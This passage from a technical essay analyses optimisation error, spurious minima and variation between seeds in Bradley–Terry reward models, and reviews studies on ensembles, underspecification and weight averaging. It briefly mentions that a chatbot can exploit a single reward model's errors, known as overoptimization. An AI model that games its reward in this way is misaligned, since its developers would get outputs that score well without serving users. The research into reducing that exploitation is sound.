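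$$L(\hat r)-L(r^*)\;\le\;2\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}|L(r)-\hat L(r)|+\inf_{r\in\mathcal F}[L(r)-L(r^*)]+\Delta.$$

More data reduce the first term, but not necessarily $\Delta$. In the earlier example with three options and one hidden unit, the average loss at the spurious minimum is 0.143 higher than at the global minimum. If the vote shares stay the same, adding more votes does not change this difference.

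Even a small $\Delta$ allows a sizeable error in the rewards. If the true and fitted reward gaps all lie between $-2$ and $2$, the second derivative of a pair's expected loss with respect to its fitted gap is at least 0.105. An excess loss of $E$ then allows a mean squared error in the gaps of up to $2E/0.105$. With unlimited data and no approximation error, $\Delta=0.01$ would still allow a root-mean-square error of 0.44, although 0.01 is less than 2% of the loss from giving every response the same reward.

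The proof only requires the trained network's training loss to be no higher than that of $\tilde r$. This is usually a weaker condition than reaching the global minimum, because $\tilde r$ isn't fitted to the noise in the sample. A network that overfits the training data can easily meet it. But using a class of networks large enough to overfit also makes the bound's first term larger, so the bound may become useless. A developer can't check the condition directly, because $\tilde r$ depends on the unknown true reward.

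Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on Bradley–Terry models, include the optimisation error in the theorem itself. They define

$$\Delta_n=\mathbb E\Big[\hat L(\hat r)-\min_{r\in\mathcal F}\hat L(r)\Big]$$

for $n$ comparisons. Their setting is closer to chatbot data than a fixed menu of responses. The reward is a function of a frozen embedding with $d$ features between 0 and 1, and two replies can be compared even if they answer different prompts. The true reward again has smoothness $\beta$. Comparisons with almost certain outcomes must be rare, and an exponent $\alpha\ge 0$ measures how rare they are. The networks in $\mathcal F$ have parameters no larger than 1 in size, and only a limited number of them may be nonzero.

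They measure error by a truncated Kullback–Leibler risk, which compares the predicted vote shares with the true ones and caps the penalty for extreme mistakes. If $\Delta_n$ is at most of order

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

ignoring logarithms and the network's depth, then the risk is at most of the same order. With $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $-2/7$. As the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 128, the permitted optimisation error therefore shrinks by a factor of four. An inequality in the proof shows where this condition comes from: the bound on the risk contains $\Delta_n$ as a separate term, next to the approximation error and a term for the complexity of the network class.

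Limiting the number of nonzero parameters makes the condition harder to meet, because this constraint is not convex and ordinary gradient descent doesn't enforce it. The condition is also hard to check, because the entropy floor usually gives far too loose an upper bound on the optimisation error for a small network.

### Maximum likelihood in preference-based reinforcement learning

In preference-based reinforcement learning, judges often compare whole runs of a system, such as two attempts by a robot at the same task. Many theories in this area start by assuming that the maximum-likelihood reward is known. For Bradley–Terry votes, this is the reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. The assumption is harmless for linear rewards, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues, because convex optimisation can get as close to the minimum as desired.

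Luo and colleagues credit Zhan and colleagues with a theory for general classes of reward functions, which can include neural networks. The theory also takes the maximum-likelihood reward as given, builds a set of plausible rewards around it, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in the set. Suppose the set contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the fitted one's. If training stops short of the maximum, the threshold for inclusion falls and the set grows. The larger set still contains the true reward if the set from a perfect fit would have, but the chosen policy may be more cautious and its guarantee weaker. Finding the least favourable network in the set is also a non-convex problem, so replacing the fitted reward with a set doesn't remove the need for global optimisation.

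## What trained reward models show

If the same network is trained twice on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and one run ends with a higher training loss, that run's loss is above the global minimum by at least the difference between the two. The gap could come from a bad local minimum or from unfinished training.

### Telling a local minimum from other differences

To tell these explanations apart, the developer can continue the worse run with smaller steps. If the gap closes, training had stopped too early. The run is probably at a spurious local minimum if the loss stays the same, the gradient is close to zero, and small random changes to the weights don't help. In that case, the final losses over many seeds should form clusters, just as two units without offsets can stop at losses of 0.936, 1.018 and 1.304 on the three options.

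The losses must also be comparable, which means averaging them over the whole training set and using the same weight penalty. Without weight decay, if the network can rank every training comparison correctly, two runs that stop at different times will have different losses even if both losses are approaching zero.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Training losses differ, and more training doesn't close the gap | A bad local minimum |
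| Training losses differ, and more training closes the gap | Unfinished training |
| Training losses are equal, but rewards for new options differ | The data don't determine the reward |
| The run with the lower training loss does worse on new comparisons | Overfitting |

Two training runs can rank new options differently even if both reach a global minimum. In the example with four options on a line, a model with two units has two equally good solutions that rank different options highest.

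Small differences in loss between repeated training runs are normal. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured them for a language model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each setting. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both did, so data order mattered about as much as the starting weights. These losses are for predicting text, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from a reward model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used reruns with a new seed as the control before comparing fine-tuning recipes, and found that the reruns varied about twice as much as the usual error bar implied.

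### Splitting the excess loss

A high final loss can also come from the embedding or from the voters. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these two sources. Let $\bar p$ be the share of annotators who prefer one option to another. An embedding $\phi$ may give several options the same features, and the reward must then treat them alike. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same under $\phi$. For any reward $r$ that depends only on $\phi$, the average loss above the entropy floor is

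$$\mathbb E\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]+\mathbb E\big[D(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

Here $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the vote share that the reward predicts, and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from predicting a share of $q$ when the true share is $p$. The first term is the embedding loss, which no choice of reward can reduce. The second term, the agreement cost, is positive when no reward produces all the averaged shares, for example because they form a cycle. It also includes any optimisation error, since it depends on the reward that training returned.

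Their example has three options in a cycle, where two-thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. An embedding that separates all three has no embedding loss, but by symmetry the best reward gives them equal values, so the agreement loss is 0.057 per comparison. If the embedding instead merges the first and third options, the averaged shares are all one half, so the agreement loss is zero but the embedding loss is 0.057. Separating the options therefore replaces embedding loss with agreement loss and leaves the total unchanged.

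Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total for embeddings with $d$ dimensions. It is the sum of a term for the embedding error and a term for the frequency of cycles:

$$2\,\mathbb E\big[(\bar p-\tilde p_{\phi})^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_d^{\,\delta}.$$

The quantity $\bar P_d^{\,\delta}$ is the weighted probability that three random options form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least $\delta$, and $\ell_\delta$ is the reward gap that predicts a share of $\tfrac12+\delta$. If each embedding keeps all the distinctions of the previous one, the first term can't increase with $d$. The cycle term has a lower bound that can't decrease. The paper concludes that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal.

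### Can a richer embedding raise the loss?

The lowest attainable loss cannot rise when embeddings are nested in this way. If a finer embedding splits one group of options into two, a reward can give both halves the old group's value, which reproduces every prediction and therefore the same loss. So if the best agreement cost rises, the embedding loss must fall by at least as much. The lower bound can still rise, even when the lowest attainable loss falls.

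The theorem does allow a real rise in the best loss, because it requires the predicted share on every pair to be no further from one half than $\tilde p_\phi$ is. This condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild, changes with the embedding. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer $a_1$ to $b$, while $a_2$ ties with both. An embedding that merges $a_1$ and $a_2$ has an averaged share of 70% against $b$, and the best total loss over the three pairs is 1.915. If the embedding separates them, the two ties force all three rewards to be equal, and the loss rises to 2.079. Without the condition, the embedding that separates them would reach 1.858.

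In the experiments, Dong and colleagues used gradient descent to fit one free score per group of options, and they don't mention such a restriction when describing the fit. The synthetic data came from several types of annotator whose preferences combined a common ranking, a cyclic component and noise. The embedding was a random binary code, and the fit used its first $d$ bits. The real data were ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench), with features from two pretrained sentence encoders.

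As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension on the synthetic, Jester and Sushi data. For MT-Bench, the paper says only that this may be the case. The results are in charts, and the text gives no loss values.

Finite data don't easily explain a rise in the total. A small number of votes can create cycles by chance, which increases the agreement cost, but the nesting argument applies to observed votes as well as to a whole population. The total could rise only if the fit and the evaluation used different comparisons, but for the real datasets, Dong and colleagues estimated both terms from the full dataset. For the synthetic data, random sampling adds some noise to the estimates but would not normally produce a steady rise.

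Spurious minima don't explain it either, because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in free scores. Incomplete optimisation remains a plausible cause. The learning rate was 0.05 with a decaying schedule, and the paper doesn't state the number of steps. Suppose there are $m$ equally common groups, the loss averages over all pairs of groups, and the scores start equal. Each step then removes about $0.025/(m-1)$ of the remaining error. At a constant learning rate, 1,000 steps remove almost all of the error with two groups, but only about a third with 64. At high dimensions, the fitted rewards would therefore stay nearly equal, so the total could fall at first and then rise.

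The results on the real datasets could have another explanation, since the paper doesn't say how it turned sentence embeddings into groups. If the groups at one dimension don't subdivide those at the previous one, the nesting argument doesn't apply. To check, one could start each fit from the coarser embedding's scores, giving each subgroup the score of the group it came from. The loss would then start where the coarser fit ended, and small gradient steps would only reduce it. If the total loss still rose, either the groups are not nested or the fit is minimising a different loss from the one in the charts.

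For the paper's DPO results, Dong and colleagues kept the chatbot fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, instead of fitting a new reward at each dimension. With a finer embedding, each average covers fewer rewards. This can raise the loss if the chatbot's own rewards are inaccurate, so a higher loss doesn't show that the best reward got worse.

### Training the embedding and reward in rounds

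Dong and colleagues also ask whether joint training finds the best embedding. In their model, each round fits a reward $r$, then multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so responses with high rewards become more common. The resulting change in embedding error equals the covariance between a pair's error and the extra weight the pair receives. If responses that the embedding represents badly get higher rewards, the error grows, and nothing in the fit prevents this.

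The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, because otherwise the next round changes their probabilities. In a ten-round synthetic experiment that started from a constant embedding, the embedding error and the total excess loss both rose. The agreement cost rose at some dimensions and fell at others.

Each round measures the loss on a different mix of responses, so this rise isn't evidence of a local minimum. The theory also assumes that every round finds the best reward. In ordinary reward-model training, the comparisons stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the features and the output weights together. This training can stop at unequal rewards, as it does on the three options.

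### Repeated runs of language-model reward models

Researchers who first studied repeated training wanted to stop a chatbot from exploiting the errors of a single reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. The five models in an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and trained for five epochs on the same data, usually from 46,000 prompts. The seed changed only the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. A larger reward model supplied the preference labels, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of them.

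Validation accuracy ranged from 60% to 75% across all the reward models, but this range does not measure variation between seeds. For the models with 44 million parameters and clean labels, the variance between the five rewards started small and almost tripled as a chatbot trained on their average. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher and grew about two and a half times. The rewards therefore differed more on the replies the chatbot learned to write than on those it wrote at the start.

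Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining too. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of them five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their mean accuracies on familiar data, with standard deviations across the 25 models, were as follows:

| Parameters | Summaries | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
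|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The models for factual consistency learned from labels on single examples, and the others learned from comparisons.

Despite these similar accuracies, two models with different pretraining seeds rated different outputs highest out of the same 16 more than half the time. This was true for both summaries and helpfulness, and at every model size. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. Training a chatbot on one of the reward models reduced the agreement further, especially when the chatbot was free to move far from its starting point.

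Eisenstein and colleagues interpret this as underspecification, meaning that many different rewards fit the preference data about equally well. The small spread in held-out accuracy supports this interpretation, since it gives no sign that any run failed badly. But models with the same held-out accuracy can have different training losses.

Later studies also found large differences between runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built on Gemma-2B-IT (about two billion parameters) and trained on the same dataset. On four categories of RewardBench, the variance across the ten models in the reward for the same reply ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in each category. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and increasing the reward gap between two replies from 0 to 2 raises the predicted vote share from 50% to 88%.

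Adding the same constant to the rewards of all replies to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so two runs can give very different rewards while agreeing on every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity with a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* also examines the variance of the gap between the chosen and rejected replies' rewards, which a shared constant doesn't affect.

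*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) separates the effect of the seed from that of the hardware, which can make even identical runs differ slightly. On the Ties category of RewardBench 2, the variance was 0.072 across five seeds and 0.008 across five runs with the same seed, so the seed caused most of the variation. But the seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data, and the benchmark scores don't show whether the training losses differed.

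Reward models can also differ in accuracy when training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the rewards are linear functions of frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so each fit is convex. Training on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets gave different accuracies on the same test set. Part of the difference came from how well the training comparisons connected to the test data.

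A larger model can do worse than a linear one. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% accuracy for a linear reward and 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Overfitting or worse features could explain this as easily as poor optimisation. A better test would be to fit a linear reward to the pretrained GPT-2's features. The fine-tuned model could have kept those features and learned the same linear reward, so if its training loss were higher, it would have missed the global minimum.

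### Averaging the weights of several runs

Another way to compare two runs is to average their weights. This often fails for small networks trained from scratch. On the three options, averaging the two swapped copies of the best two-unit network raises the loss by 0.123. Researchers call such a rise a loss barrier. Both copies are global minima, so a barrier doesn't show that either run is inferior.

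Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged reward models that had all started from the same pretrained language model. They tested for a barrier in accuracy instead of loss. For two runs with weights $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, they checked whether

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The reward models were small versions of Google's PaLM, trained for 10,000 steps to judge summaries, with a larger PaLM model supplying the preferences. On 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other models, the inequality held for runs that differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. All the accuracies were about 76%.

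A loss barrier can go undetected when only accuracy is measured. Averaging the two swapped copies makes option $-1$ tie with option $0$. The accuracy formula that Ramé and colleagues use counts ties as correct, so accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while the loss gets worse. Exact ties are rare in large models, but averaging can also shrink the gaps between rewards, which may raise the loss without changing any ranking.

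They also trained two models after swapping 25% of the labels. The averaged model was less accurate on the swapped training pairs than the two models' individual accuracies would predict, and more accurate on the other training pairs and on new data. Since a quarter of the pairs had swapped labels, overall training accuracy falls if the drop on those pairs is more than three times the gain on the rest. This is plausible because the charts span about four percentage points for the swapped pairs and less than one for the others. Averaging may therefore improve a reward model by undoing some of its fit to the training data, rather than by finding a lower training loss.

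Successful weight averaging suggests that runs with a shared pretrained start end up close together. If they do, the network is roughly linear in the weights between them, as in the theory of very wide networks, and the Bradley–Terry loss is roughly convex there. Averaging the weights should then give almost the same rewards as averaging the outputs. Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods had similar accuracy on new summaries. They attribute this to the shared pretraining and note that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random weights. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages the weights of chatbots trained on different rewards, also relies on a good pretrained start.

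But runs can converge to the same minimum without it being the global one. In the one-unit example, runs that start at $-0.5$ and $-2$ both end at $-0.847$, the spurious minimum. Their average is the same point, so there is no barrier between them. Fine-tuning runs that begin from the same pretrained weights may likewise explore only one region, so they are weak evidence about minima elsewhere. The separate pretraining runs of Eisenstein and colleagues offer more varied starting points but require much more compute.

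If averaging the weights of separate runs fails, the runs may still lie in the same low-loss region. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) shows that a curved path sometimes connects two minima better than a straight one.

None of these experiments compares a trained reward network with a certified optimum, though such a comparison is possible on a small scale. With 27 options, two features and two hidden units, enumeration requires solving fewer than a million small convex problems. A developer could collect real votes on the options, run gradient descent from many seeds, and count how often it reaches the certified loss.
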